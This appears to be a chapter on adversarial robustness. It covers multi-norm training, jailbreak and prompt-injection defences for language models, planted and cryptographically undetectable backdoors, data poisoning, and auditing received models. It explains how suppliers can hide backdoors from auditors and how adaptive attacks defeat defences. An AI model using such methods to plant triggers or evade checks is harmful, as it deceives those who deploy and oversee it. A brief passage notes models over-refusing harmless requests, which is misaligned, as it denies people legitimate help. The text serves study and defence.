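The ℓ1 norm of a perturbation is the sum of the absolute changes it makes to the input's values. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ1 budget of 2000/255, or about 7.8, is enough to turn two black pixels white. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 can't do that, but can change all 3,072 values by 4/255 each. Those changes add up to about 48, which exceeds the ℓ1 budget, so neither perturbation set contains the other.

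The linear classifier from earlier shows how a defence against ℓ∞ attacks can make a model more vulnerable to ℓ1 attacks. An ℓ∞ attack lowers the score by its budget times the sum of the absolute weights, while an ℓ1 attack lowers it by its budget times the largest absolute weight. Replacing 3,072 weights of size 0.01 with 100 weights of size 0.05 reduces the drop from the ℓ∞ attack from 0.48 to 0.08, but increases the drop from the ℓ1 attack from 0.08 to 0.39.

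Tramèr and Boneh prove that the conflict is sometimes unavoidable, using a problem that Tsipras and colleagues designed to show a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. The problem has 10,000 weak features and one strong feature, which is +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.04 can reverse the average of the weak features but cannot flip the strong one. An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip the strong feature, but spreading that budget over the weak features would move each by only 0.0002.

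Consider an input whose strong feature suggests +1 and whose weak features suggest −1. It could be an input of class +1 after the ℓ∞ attack or an input of class −1 after the ℓ1 attack. The two attacks produce exactly the same distribution of inputs, with opposite correct labels, so every answer that is right in one case is wrong in the other. The same argument applies when the features suggest the opposite classes. For any classifier, therefore,

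$$\text{accuracy under } \ell_\infty \text{ attack} + \text{accuracy under } \ell_1 \text{ attack} \le 100\%.$$

A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy under the first attack and 5% under the second, while one that uses only the weak features has about 2% and 98%. More training data would not help, because the bound applies to every classifier. But the result depends on the attack budgets. With an ℓ1 budget below 1, the attacker can't flip the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only this feature has 95% accuracy under both attacks.

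A similar theorem covers small rotations and shifts. Tramèr and Boneh arrange the features in a grid and let the attacker move the strong feature to any of N positions. If the classifier relies on the strong feature, the attacker can hide it among the weak ones. If the classifier ignores all N positions, it must rely on the weak features, which an ℓ∞ attacker can reverse. The average error over the two attacks is at least 50%, minus a term proportional to 1/√N.

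### Training against several attacks

One remedy is to run several attacks on each training image, then train the network on either the perturbed version with the highest loss or all of them. The table gives Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 results for perturbations of up to 4/255 in the ℓ∞ norm and 2000/255 in the ℓ1 norm. The last column counts an image only if the network classifies it correctly under both attacks.

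| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| ℓ1 only | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Both, all versions | 91.1% | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Both, worst version | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

Here, training against ℓ1 attacks gave considerable ℓ∞ robustness, but ℓ∞ training gave little ℓ1 robustness. If the two kinds of robustness did not conflict, one network could reach 66.2%, the lower of the two specialised networks' scores, against both attacks. Training on the worst version came within about five points of that. Both jointly trained networks reached 100% accuracy on their training images, so the shortfall appears only on new images.

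MNIST was harder. Separate networks reached 91.1% accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks, 78.5% against ℓ1 and 71.8% against ℓ2, but the best joint network classified only 52.4% of images correctly under all three.

Gradient masking was partly responsible. The network trained only against ℓ∞ attacks was 78.1% accurate against ℓ2 PGD but 14.0% accurate against an attack that uses no gradients. Most MNIST pixels are black, and brightening one slightly has almost no effect on the network until the pixel passes the threshold at 0.3, so the gradient doesn't help an attack choose which pixels to brighten. The joint networks also learned thresholds, which weakened the ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks used in their own training, so evaluations need a gradient-free attack for each norm.

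Recent work has made joint training more efficient, but robustness to every norm at once is still low. *Robust CurveMoE* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) starts with one network robust to ℓ1 attacks and another robust to ℓ∞ attacks, and finds a curve between their weights along which the intermediate networks also work well. Networks near each end are better against the attacks that the network at that end resists, and some in the middle are better against ℓ2 attacks. The final model takes several versions of three layers from points on this curve, and a router picks a version for each input.

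On CIFAR-100, with budgets of 12 (ℓ1), 0.5 (ℓ2) and 8/255 (ℓ∞), the model withstood all three attacks on 18.23% of images, compared with 15.86% for the better of two earlier methods. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it scored 39.65%, compared with 37.52% for the better earlier method. An attacker may also steer an input towards a version that is weak against the current attack. Zhang and Wang reduce this risk by excluding points on the curve whose worst accuracy across the three norms is more than two percentage points below the best. The router's abrupt choices can also mislead gradient-based attacks, so these scores depend on how well AutoAttack handles them.

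### Rotations, weather and combined attacks

Training against small pixel changes gives almost no protection against shifts and rotations. In Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 experiments, an attacker could shift an image by up to 3 pixels and rotate it by up to 30 degrees. Under the worst such change, an ordinary network had 5.9% accuracy, and one trained against small pixel changes (ℓ∞ perturbations) had about 9%. Training on both attacks, using whichever altered version of each image was worse for the network, gave 65.7% accuracy against an attacker who could choose either.

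This attacker had to pick one type of change per image. When the attacker could combine a smaller rotation and shift with a smaller amount of ℓ∞ noise, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0%, and on MNIST from 83.8% to 62.6%. Combining ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise lowered accuracy much less, from 61.1% to 58.0%.

Mixing norms adds little to an attack, as the case of a linear score shows. If an attacker uses half of each norm's budget, each part lowers the score by half as much as the full attack would. The total drop is the average of the drops from the two full attacks, so it can't exceed the larger one. This limit doesn't apply to combining rotation with noise, because rotation doesn't simply add a fixed perturbation to the noise.

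Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, found that adversarial training makes models more robust to high-frequency natural corruptions, such as pixel noise, but less robust to low-frequency ones, such as fog. This is consistent with Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues' finding that adversarial training increases margins most at high frequencies.

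Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, fine-tuned networks against 21 attacks. Three were ℓp attacks, and the rest included adversarial versions of snow, fog, blur and image compression. When they fine-tuned an ℓ∞-robust network on one attack after another, ℓp training improved robustness to most of the other attacks, but training on most of the others reduced ℓp robustness. This sequential training slightly reduced accuracy overall when the changes were summed over all pairs of attacks.

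Switching attacks at every training step worked much better. The researchers' method chooses the next attack based on how each one has recently affected the losses. The table compares this method on CIFAR-10 with choosing attacks at random and with PCGrad, which runs every attack at each step and adjusts the gradients to reduce conflicts. The times are averages over three datasets.

| Method | Clean | Average under attack | Time |
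|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 82.90% | 33.51% | – |
| Random choice | 84.62% | 51.41% | 40 minutes |
| Adaptive choice | 85.26% | 51.79% | 40 minutes |
| PCGrad | 84.44% | 52.07% | 13 hours |

Nearly all the improvement comes from including the attacks in training. Choosing them adaptively adds 0.4 points over choosing them randomly, about as much as results vary between runs. PCGrad takes 20 times as long for a similarly small gain.

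These scores are weighted averages over separate attacks, so a network could classify about half the images correctly under each attack but almost none correctly under all 21. The scores also depend on the strength of the non-ℓp attacks, which the researchers adjusted until most of them reduced the original network's accuracy to between 20% and 60%.

On SVHN, the researchers gave snow, fog and blur extra weight, and average accuracy under these three attacks rose from 41.67% to 63.81%. Clean accuracy also rose, from 80.40% to 93.86%, so part of the gain under attack probably came from better accuracy in general.

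### When a small change alters the right answer

Training on more perturbations relies on the assumption that they don't change the correct label. If a perturbation turns a 3 into a 5, a network that still predicts "3" counts as robust but is wrong. Tramèr and colleagues call this excessive invariance. The perturbed image is an invariance-based example, the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example, in which the prediction changes but the true class does not.

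An automatic method for making such examples starts with an MNIST digit and finds the closest training image of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts. It then moves the digit towards that image as far as the budget allows. One researcher also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, the automatic method succeeded on 37% of digits and editing by hand succeeded on 88%.

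The researchers then tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at this budget. On the automatically altered digits, its answer matched the original label 96% of the time and people's new labels 63% of the time. On the hand-edited digits, it agreed with people 12% of the time, close to the 10% expected from random guessing. The certificate is mathematically correct, but it guarantees that the prediction stays the same even when the alteration changes which digit people see.

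Adversarial training causes the same problem. One test used digits that had been altered automatically within a budget of 0.3 and that people then labeled differently. An ordinary network agreed with the new labels 33% of the time, and a network trained with PGD at 0.3 never did. The sample is small, because the automatic method succeeded on only 21 of 100 digits at this budget. But in a series of networks trained with increasing budgets, those with larger budgets also agreed with people less. Even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 agreed with people less often than an ordinary one.

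A network can learn to ignore changes that alter the true class without losing accuracy on the test set, because tidy datasets contain features that predict the label but do not define it. Suppose one feature is always +0.5 or −0.5 in the collected data, and its sign determines the true class. Another is +1 or −1 and happens to match the class in 95% of the data. If training allows perturbations of up to 0.9, an attacker can flip the sign of the first feature but not the second, so the network learns to rely on the second. Changing the first feature from +0.5 to −0.1 then changes the true class but not the network's answer.

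Also training on rotated and shifted digits made the networks agree with people more often, but they still did worse than an undefended network. Smaller budgets reduce the problem, but no single budget suits every image. Tramèr and colleagues argue that any norm is only a rough measure of whether two images mean the same thing, because a perfect measure would be enough to solve the classification task.

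There is evidence that ℓ∞ changes of 25/255 can reliably fool people on the colour photographs in CIFAR-10. This is about three times the standard budget of 8/255, but Bartoldson and colleagues' human study suggests that even 8/255 makes some images unrecognisable.

### Text has no small pixel changes

Text has no equivalent of changing every pixel slightly. An attacker can instead misspell a word, replace it with a synonym or rewrite the whole sentence. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes these as character-, word- and sentence-level attacks, and argues that most defences cover only one level.

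The collected studies show that attacks at each level can cause serious damage. Visually similar or invisible characters reduced one hate-speech detector's accuracy from 91.8% to 13.1%. Another detector misclassified 90.7% of texts that a language model had rewritten to fool it. In a third study, rewriting fooled a misinformation detector only 15.7% of the time. The studies used different detectors and data, so these figures don't show which kind of attack is strongest.

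Chai and colleagues propose using a language model to rewrite each incoming text several times, then averaging the detector's scores for the original and the rewrites. If the detector gives an attacker's text a 20% probability of being harmful but gives each of four rewrites 90%, the average is 76%, so the detector still flags the text. They also use several detectors, trained adversarially in alternation with a network that weights their predictions.

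Averaging can work even when the type of attack is unknown, but only if the rewrites keep the harmful meaning and the detector classifies most of them correctly. An attacker who knows about the defence could search for wording whose rewrites also escape detection. Rewriting also adds several language-model calls to every check.

### Perturbing embeddings and activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each into a vector called an embedding. An attacker who can only submit text must choose from a fixed list of tokens, so they cannot apply PGD directly to the text. They can search over token strings instead, but this is slow. For example, a search with 500 steps and 512 candidates per step needs 256,000 forward passes for a single prompt.

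Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, perturb the embeddings instead. If e(x) is the list of embeddings for a harmful request x and y is a refusal, the core of the method is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L\big(\theta, e(x)+\delta, y\big)\Big].$$

The inner attack needs only a few gradient steps because it can move the embeddings in any direction. One version of the method also makes the harmful answer less likely and trains on ordinary conversations to keep the model useful. The method reportedly made five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters much more robust to several attacks that change the text.

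Robustness to embedding perturbations is not guaranteed to transfer to changes in the text. Suppose the nearest other token's embedding is 0.8 away and the training budget is 0.1. The perturbation set then contains no text except the original prompt. Training can still help, because it makes the model less sensitive to movement in every direction, including towards other tokens. But replacing a token moves its embedding at least eight times as far as training covered, and the model may respond very differently at that distance. An attacker can also add tokens, which perturbing the existing embeddings cannot reproduce.

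Latent adversarial training perturbs the activations in a later layer. If h(x) is the output of the early layers and g is the rest of the model, the inner attack searches for a small δ that maximises the loss of g(h(x) + δ). Many prompts may lead to similar activations, so one perturbation can represent attacks that nobody has written yet. However, the attack may create some activations that no prompt could produce, and some real prompts may produce activations that would require a larger δ than the attack allows.

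Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, found that perturbing a model's internal activations usually gave better robustness to new attacks and better performance on unperturbed data than perturbing its inputs. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, chose perturbations to elicit specific harmful answers. They report that this improved resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) more than training on adversarial token strings found by search, with orders of magnitude less computation.

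Later work found large gaps in this robustness. *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) counted a harmful request as a failure if any of several attacks succeeded, which is the text version of requiring an image classifier to withstand perturbations under every norm. By this measure, attacks succeeded on more than 50% of requests to models with earlier defences. Training on both altered text and perturbed embeddings reduced this to below 20% and took about as long as methods that perturb only embeddings.

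Attacks designed for a particular defence are harder to withstand. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences for language models, some of them based on training. Attack success rates had been near zero in the original evaluations of most of these defences, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

Refusing harmless requests is the language-model version of excessive invariance. Someone asking how to kill a frozen computer program uses some of the same words as someone planning violence, but the right answer is different. Training a model to refuse everything that resembles a harmful request can make it refuse the question about the program too. Multiple-choice tests may not reveal this, because the model only has to pick an answer and cannot refuse. A better check is to send ordinary requests, including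 some that resemble harmful ones, in the chat format users see.

### Adversarial training in deployed models

Companies also train deployed models against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document, email or web page that the model reads while working for a user. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes an automated system that searches for hidden instructions that make Gemini misuse a user's data. Google DeepMind then fine-tunes Gemini on these cases to ignore the hidden instructions and carry out the user's request.

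Google DeepMind reports that adversarial training made prompt injection attacks substantially less successful without noticeably harming ordinary performance, but did not make the model immune. It also found that more capable models are not necessarily more secure, and that defences that work against fixed attacks can fail once the attacker adapts. The company therefore combines adversarial training with other safeguards. OpenAI's Atlas browser also uses an adversarially trained model, and OpenAI said in a December 2025 post about the browser that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

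These attacks are not small perturbations, since the attacker may control a whole web page and the text can be long, fluent and unlike anything in training. Whether an instruction is legitimate depends on its source, so the model may be right to follow a sentence when the user types it but not when it appears in an email. A perturbation budget in embedding space does not capture this difference. The training follows the same loop as PGD training, but the set of possible attacks has no useful size limit. Success against the automated search is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than success against PGD within a fixed pixel budget.

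## Checking a received model for planted sensitivity

Many organisations use models that someone else trained. Adversarial training tries to enlarge the margin around every training input, but a malicious supplier can do the reverse for a few chosen inputs, making their margins almost zero so that a negligible change flips the output. The supplier may keep ordinary margins elsewhere so that nobody notices.

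In *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024) prove that every classification task in their framework allows at least one of three things: a backdoor that works as a hidden ownership mark, a defence against adversarial examples, or an attack that fools every defender with limited computing power. Some tasks allow both the ownership mark and the defence, so backdoors and robustness are not strict opposites.

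### Two ways to shrink a margin

By the earlier margin estimate, an attacker can shrink a margin by reducing the logit gap or increasing the gap's gradient. The image in the linear example had a score of 0.8 and a margin of 6.6/255. The attacker could cut that margin to 0.01/255, a hundredth of a colour level, by lowering the score to 0.0012 or raising the gradient's ℓ1 norm from 30.72 to about 20,400.

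In a linear classifier, either change would affect every other image, and lowering all the scores by 0.8 would probably change clean accuracy noticeably. A deep network can bend its decision boundary towards one image and leave the rest of the boundary almost unchanged.

If the sensitivity comes from a small gap between scores, the recipient can see a near tie, but only on the chosen image. If it comes from a large gradient, the scores can look confident, and the recipient has to compute the gradient or run an attack to notice anything.

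### Labels that depend on the graphics card

In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026), Möller, Imgrund and colleagues shrank the gap so far that the attacker does not need to change the input. The same model gives the same image different labels on two different graphics processors (GPUs).

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions, and different GPUs add in different orders. In one demonstration, a calculation whose exact answer is 1 gave about 0.99999994 on an Nvidia A100 and 0.99999905 on an H100. Such differences are usually harmless because the gaps between a model's logits are far larger.

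Let g be the exact gap between two classes at the chosen image, and let e₁ and e₂ be the rounding errors in that gap on two GPUs. The labels differ when the two computed gaps have opposite signs:

$$(g + e_1)(g + e_2) < 0 .$$

If e₁ is 0.000003 and e₂ is −0.000001, this happens only when g lies between −0.000003 and 0.000001. Each GPU has a slightly different decision boundary, and the attacker has to place the chosen image in the thin gap between the two.

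Möller and colleagues tested three ImageNet models: two convolutional networks (ResNet-18 and EfficientNetV2-S) and a vision transformer. They used five Nvidia GPU platforms, including a virtual partition of an A100. For each pair of platforms, they ran the attack 100 times, each time on a fresh copy of the model and a randomly chosen training image.

They report success rates above 94% for every pair except ResNet-18 on the A100 and its partition, which compute identical results and leave no rounding difference to exploit. The 94% figure seems to describe the averages for each GPU, because the transformer averaged 94% on the H100 with a standard deviation of 6 points, so at least one pair must have been lower. The altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance, so an accuracy test would be unlikely to raise suspicion.

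Moving the boundary next to the image alone gave 56% success on the transformer. Further small changes, which affected the rounding, raised this to 96%. Success fell as the number of target images grew, and the attack became ineffective beyond four, probably because the boundary then has to bend in several places at once. An attacker can also single out one GPU from all the others. This worked more than 90% of the time in most cases, but only 64% to 69% for the transformer on three of the GPUs.

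### What disabled these backdoors

The table shows the share of backdoors that still worked after two of the countermeasures Möller and colleagues tried. Each fine-tuning step used 256 ordinary ImageNet training images.

| Countermeasure | Transformer | ResNet-18 | EfficientNetV2-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower (mixed) precision | about 25% | about 10% | about 20% |
| One fine-tuning step | 5.98% | 0.34% | 0.00% |
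| Three fine-tuning steps | 0.62% | 0.22% | 0.00% |

Fine-tuning works well because even a tiny change to the weights can shift the gap by more than the rounding errors. Varying the number of images per batch was unreliable because it left anywhere from nearly all to almost none of the backdoors working, depending on the model and GPUs.

Random noise had little effect on the backdoor until it reached about 1,000 times the spacing between neighbouring stored numbers, and then the backdoor's success rate dropped quickly. For a 32-bit value between 0.5 and 1, this threshold is about 0.00006, or 1/65 of a colour level, so noise too faint to see should be enough to disrupt the backdoor.

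However, in all these tests, a backdoor counts as disabled once the two GPUs give the same label. That label may be wrong, and the image may still be very close to the boundary. Suppose fine-tuning moves the gap from 0.000001 to 0.001. The label no longer depends on the GPU, but if the gradient is as large as in the linear example, changing every colour value by a hundredth of a level can still flip it. Recipients should therefore measure margins again after fine-tuning.

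Möller and colleagues did not include adversarial training among these countermeasures. Like ordinary fine-tuning, it changes the weights, so it would probably disrupt the rounding too. It should also widen the margins around the images it trains on. But a real attacker can choose an image that the recipient does not have, and in Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment, margins grew only around the images used. A short round of adversarial fine-tuning might therefore leave a planted boundary close to its target.

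### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A supplier may also be able to plant a trigger near every input. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that outsources the training of a loan classifier. The supplier keeps a secret key and uses it to sell applicants tiny changes, such as a different last digit in the loan amount, that guarantee approval. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can tell the model from an honestly trained one. ("Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the model.)

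"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that a supplier can hide a backdoor from two kinds of auditor. The first can only submit inputs and see outputs. A supplier can hide a backdoor in any classifier from this auditor by using digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered classifier treats part of the input as a signature on the rest and changes its output if the signature is valid. Nobody without the key can find even one input on which the altered and original classifiers differ. But an auditor who can inspect the model's internals may well find the part that checks signatures.

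The other auditor sees everything, which *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) defines as all the weights, parameters and training data. For this auditor, the proof covers certain networks with a single hidden layer of randomly drawn weights. The supplier runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. To detect the pattern hidden in those numbers, the auditor would have to solve mathematical problems that cryptographers believe are intractable.

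A good score against PGD or AutoAttack is no evidence that this kind of backdoor is absent. Suppose honest training always produces a robust classifier, so honest models reliably pass a robustness test. If the test also reliably failed backdoored models, it would tell the two apart, which the theorem rules out for any efficient test.

If the recipient can certify a model, the certificate still protects against small triggers, because a correct proof that no perturbation within the budget changes a prediction also rules out any trigger within that budget. But the theorem implies that no efficient method can certify the honest models at that budget. Such a method would have to fail on the backdoored models, so it could tell the two apart, which the theorem rules out.

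The result for auditors who see everything is also narrower than it sounds. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that it requires weights drawn from a known random distribution and avoids the complications of passing signals through several layers. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that for one of the two constructions, someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. An ordinary attack could then show that the network is fragile, but not that anyone planted a backdoor in it.

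Later work extends the idea to other networks. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) relies on obfuscation, a cryptographic method that makes a program unreadable without changing what it does. Bogdanov and colleagues consider this far from practical, and models without a backdoor would have to contain obfuscated code as well. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) study the pre-trained image classifiers that people use in practice.

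Bogdanov and colleagues' own backdoor plants excessive invariance, the opposite of planted sensitivity. In networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the supplier can add a secret vector to any input and barely change the output. Tests for small changes with large effects would miss this backdoor, and adversarial training does not penalize it. No algorithm, however slow, can reliably tell the backdoored network from one without the backdoor.

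*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who can only mislabel training data cannot plant a trigger condition that is easy to install but too hard for a defender to work out. If training on the poisoned data taught the model to recognise triggers, a defender can run the same training and learn to recognise them too. The defender needs as many labelled examples as the attacker used, including inputs with triggers, which someone must first find. The result also does not cover a supplier who writes the weights directly or controls the random numbers.

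### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Some defences protect against backdoors without detecting them. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that a form of randomised smoothing protects against triggers much smaller than the noise it adds, even if the supplier is malicious. But more noise lowers accuracy, and a supplier who knows the noise level can plant a backdoor with a larger trigger.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes another way to evade smoothing. The supplier can give wrong labels to a whole neighbourhood of the target, so that most noisy copies of it are mislabelled too. Overall accuracy barely changes, because the neighbourhood is a tiny part of the input space.

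The paper's alternative is to query the model far from the suspicious input. Its example is a program that adds numbers, wrapping around at some limit, but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two answers. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, so a majority vote over many random choices of u is almost always right. The program never receives the original question, so a wrong answer planted for that question does no harm.

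The same approach works for a model whose correct output is nearly linear in its input. The defender picks two random points on a line through the suspicious input and extrapolates from the model's outputs there to estimate the correct output at that input. The defender repeats this several times and takes the median estimate. Each point on its own is distributed like an ordinary input, so the supplier cannot corrupt the outputs at many such points without lowering the model's accuracy.

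Extending the line magnifies errors. Suppose the suspicious input is at position 0 and the two random points are at 0.9 and 1.0, with correct outputs of 2.8 and 3.0. The line gives 1.0 at position 0. If the model outputs 3.01 instead of 3.0, the line gives 0.91, so an error of 0.01 becomes an error of 0.09. The magnification increases with the number of input values, because random points then tend to lie close together at the far end of the line. For an input with 3,072 values, the basic guarantee requires the model's error on most inputs to be about 61,000 times smaller than the error allowed on the suspicious one.

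The paper also covers polynomials and some simple functions of binary inputs, such as shallow decision trees. Photograph classification does not obviously fit any of these families, so the result proves that a backdoor can be removed without being detected first, but it does not yet provide a method for image models.

### Where the mirror image breaks down

Most backdoor attackers want a model that is stable on every input except those containing their trigger, so they don't want tiny changes to flip its output. The trigger can be large.

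Suppose the trigger is a white square of 3 × 3 pixels in a black corner of an image. It changes 27 colour values by 1 each, so its ℓ∞ norm is 1, far above the usual budget of 8/255, and its ℓ2 norm is about 5.2, far above the usual 0.5. If adding the trigger moves the logit gap linearly from 10 to −10, the gradient of the gap has an ℓ2 norm of about 3.85 and an ℓ1 norm of 20. The margins are 2.6 in the ℓ2 norm and 0.5, or about 127/255, in the ℓ∞ norm.

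This network could pass every robustness test at the standard budgets, even if the tests used a perfect attack or a certificate, and still contain the backdoor. If the trigger is instead a faint pattern that changes each pixel by at most 8/255, local robustness at that budget rules it out. The comparison with adversarial training therefore holds for faint triggers but not for patches. How adversarial training affects whether a model learns triggers from poisoned data is a separate question.

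The sensitivity to a patch must still exist somewhere in the network. In *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (2022), Zheng, Tang and colleagues looked for it in individual channels, the separate outputs of a convolutional layer. They planted a backdoor in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, using BadNets, an early attack that adds a fixed pattern to some training images and changes their labels. Then they measured how much each channel changed when they added the pattern to test images.

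A few channels in some layers reacted extremely strongly. Most of these also had an unusually high upper bound on their Lipschitz constant. For channel k in layer l, the bound is

$$\lVert w_k \rVert_2 \prod_{i=1}^{l-1} \sigma(W_i),$$

where w_k contains the channel's own weights and σ(W_i) is the largest singular value of layer i's weights. The product is the same for every channel in a layer, so only the channel's own weights matter for the comparison. A recipient can compute this without any data and without knowing the trigger.

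Zheng and colleagues remove channels whose bound is well above their layer's average. They report that this greatly reduces attack success with little loss of clean accuracy. However, the correlation they show comes from one network and one simple attack, and a high bound does not prove that a channel is malicious.

The method also depends on the backdoor using few channels. Suppose a layer has 64 channels, 63 with a norm of 1 and one with a norm of 4. A cut-off three standard deviations above the mean is 2.2, so the method removes the channel with the norm of 4. If 16 of the 64 channels have a norm of 4, the higher mean and standard deviation raise the cut-off to 5.6, and the method removes nothing.

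Zheng and colleagues' result is evidence for the large-gradient route, but only along the direction of the trigger. The input gradient on a clean image may not reveal this sensitivity, because a channel followed by a ReLU can output zero, and so contribute nothing to the gradient, until the trigger is strong enough.

### Checks a recipient can run

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) summarises a US intelligence research programme on detecting backdoors in finished models. Weight analysis and trigger inversion stood out among the approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the parameters. It is fast, but it works best on small models when the recipient has comparable models for reference. Trigger inversion searches for the input pattern that activates the backdoor. It takes much more computation, but was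 arguably the most successful method, especially as models grew.

The table lists what a recipient can try.

| Check | What it can find or remove | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Logit gaps and margins on the recipient's own inputs | Near ties and steep gradients at those inputs | A boundary planted next to any other input |
| The same inputs on several GPUs and at several precisions | Labels that depend on rounding | Target inputs that are not in the test |
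| PGD, AutoAttack and margin curves | Small triggers that a search can reach | Large patches and triggers that need a secret key |
| Channel norms and other weight statistics | A few unusually sensitive channels | Backdoors spread over many channels, and faint traces in large models |
| Trigger inversion | A pattern that gives many inputs the same wrong label | Kinds of trigger that the search does not cover |
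| Fine-tuning on trusted data | Backdoors that depend on exact weights | Backdoors built to survive further training |
| Noise or input filters in use | Triggers smaller than the noise, or recognisable ones | Larger or less conspicuous triggers |

A working trigger does not prove sabotage. Reese and colleagues found that honestly trained models often develop "natural" trojans, for example by learning to associate cows with grass, and trigger inversion can find these as well. Natural trojans are still weaknesses that someone could exploit.

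A negative result is weaker evidence than it looks, because attackers test their backdoors against known defences. *The Eminence in Shadow* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) lists ten attacks on image models and classifies three, including its own, as resistant both to methods that detect triggers in inputs and to methods that repair the model.

Fine-tuning can leave planted sensitivity fully intact. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that a supplier can convert any network into one that gives the same outputs but does not change under gradient descent. A recipient who fine-tunes such a network would at least see that the weights stay the same, which is a warning sign. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem, because the methods in the programme reduced the threat but could not show that a model was clean.

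When the model is in use, a recipient can guard against labels that depend on rounding by sending any input with a tiny logit gap to a person or a second model. If the gaps on ordinary inputs were spread evenly between 0 and 10, a threshold of 0.001 would affect only one input in 10,000. Möller and colleagues did not test this safeguard, and it would not help against a trigger that produces a confident wrong answer.

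Large language models are the hardest models to check. Reese and colleagues consider the usual detection methods computationally infeasible for them, because there are so many possible text inputs and a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation. They recommend checking where the data and model came from, having a dedicated team test the model adversarially, filtering during use, and monitoring continuously.

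If the supplier cooperates, checks on the training process can give stronger assurance than tests of the finished model. The supplier can provide a cryptographic proof that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. The proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, since tampering with those alone is enough to plant a backdoor. The recipient can supply these numbers, or several independent servers can generate them jointly. But producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself. The approach suits a supplier who only provides computing power, and is much harder to apply when the recipient also relies on the supplier to decide how to train the model.

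## Adversarial training on data that may be poisoned

An attacker may be able to plant a backdoor by tampering with the training data, without touching the finished model. In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger to images of other classes and relabels them as the target class. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels unchanged. A person checking the data could spot a dirty-label image, such as a 3 labelled as a 7, but the trigger is the only thing wrong with a clean-label image. The attack success rate is the share of test images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class when the trigger is added.

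Adversarial training protects a model only against the changes that the inner attack can make. It also alters which features the model learns, which can help an attacker who has poisoned the data.

### A sticker that adversarial training makes more effective

In *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) trained networks on the same poisoned data with and without PGD. The poisoned images kept their correct labels and had a small sticker in the bottom-right corner, 3 × 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 21 × 21 on ImageNet.

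| Dataset | PGD budget | Attack success, ordinary training | Attack success, PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 17.2% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 64.1% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | 8/255 | 3.9% | 65.4% |

The attacker poisoned 5% of the training examples. On CIFAR-10 this is 2,500 images, or half of the target class. On ImageNet the 5% cannot refer to the whole training set, because each of the 1,000 classes has only about 0.1% of the images. Smaller attacks showed the same pattern. On CIFAR-10, attack success rose from 15.2% to 88.9% with 1% poisoning, and from 31.1% to 69.8% with a one-pixel sticker.

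Interval bound propagation trains on a computed upper bound of the worst-case loss instead of running an attack. It also raised the backdoor's success rate on CIFAR-10, from 81.8% to 100% with only 0.5% poisoning, so PGD itself is not the cause.

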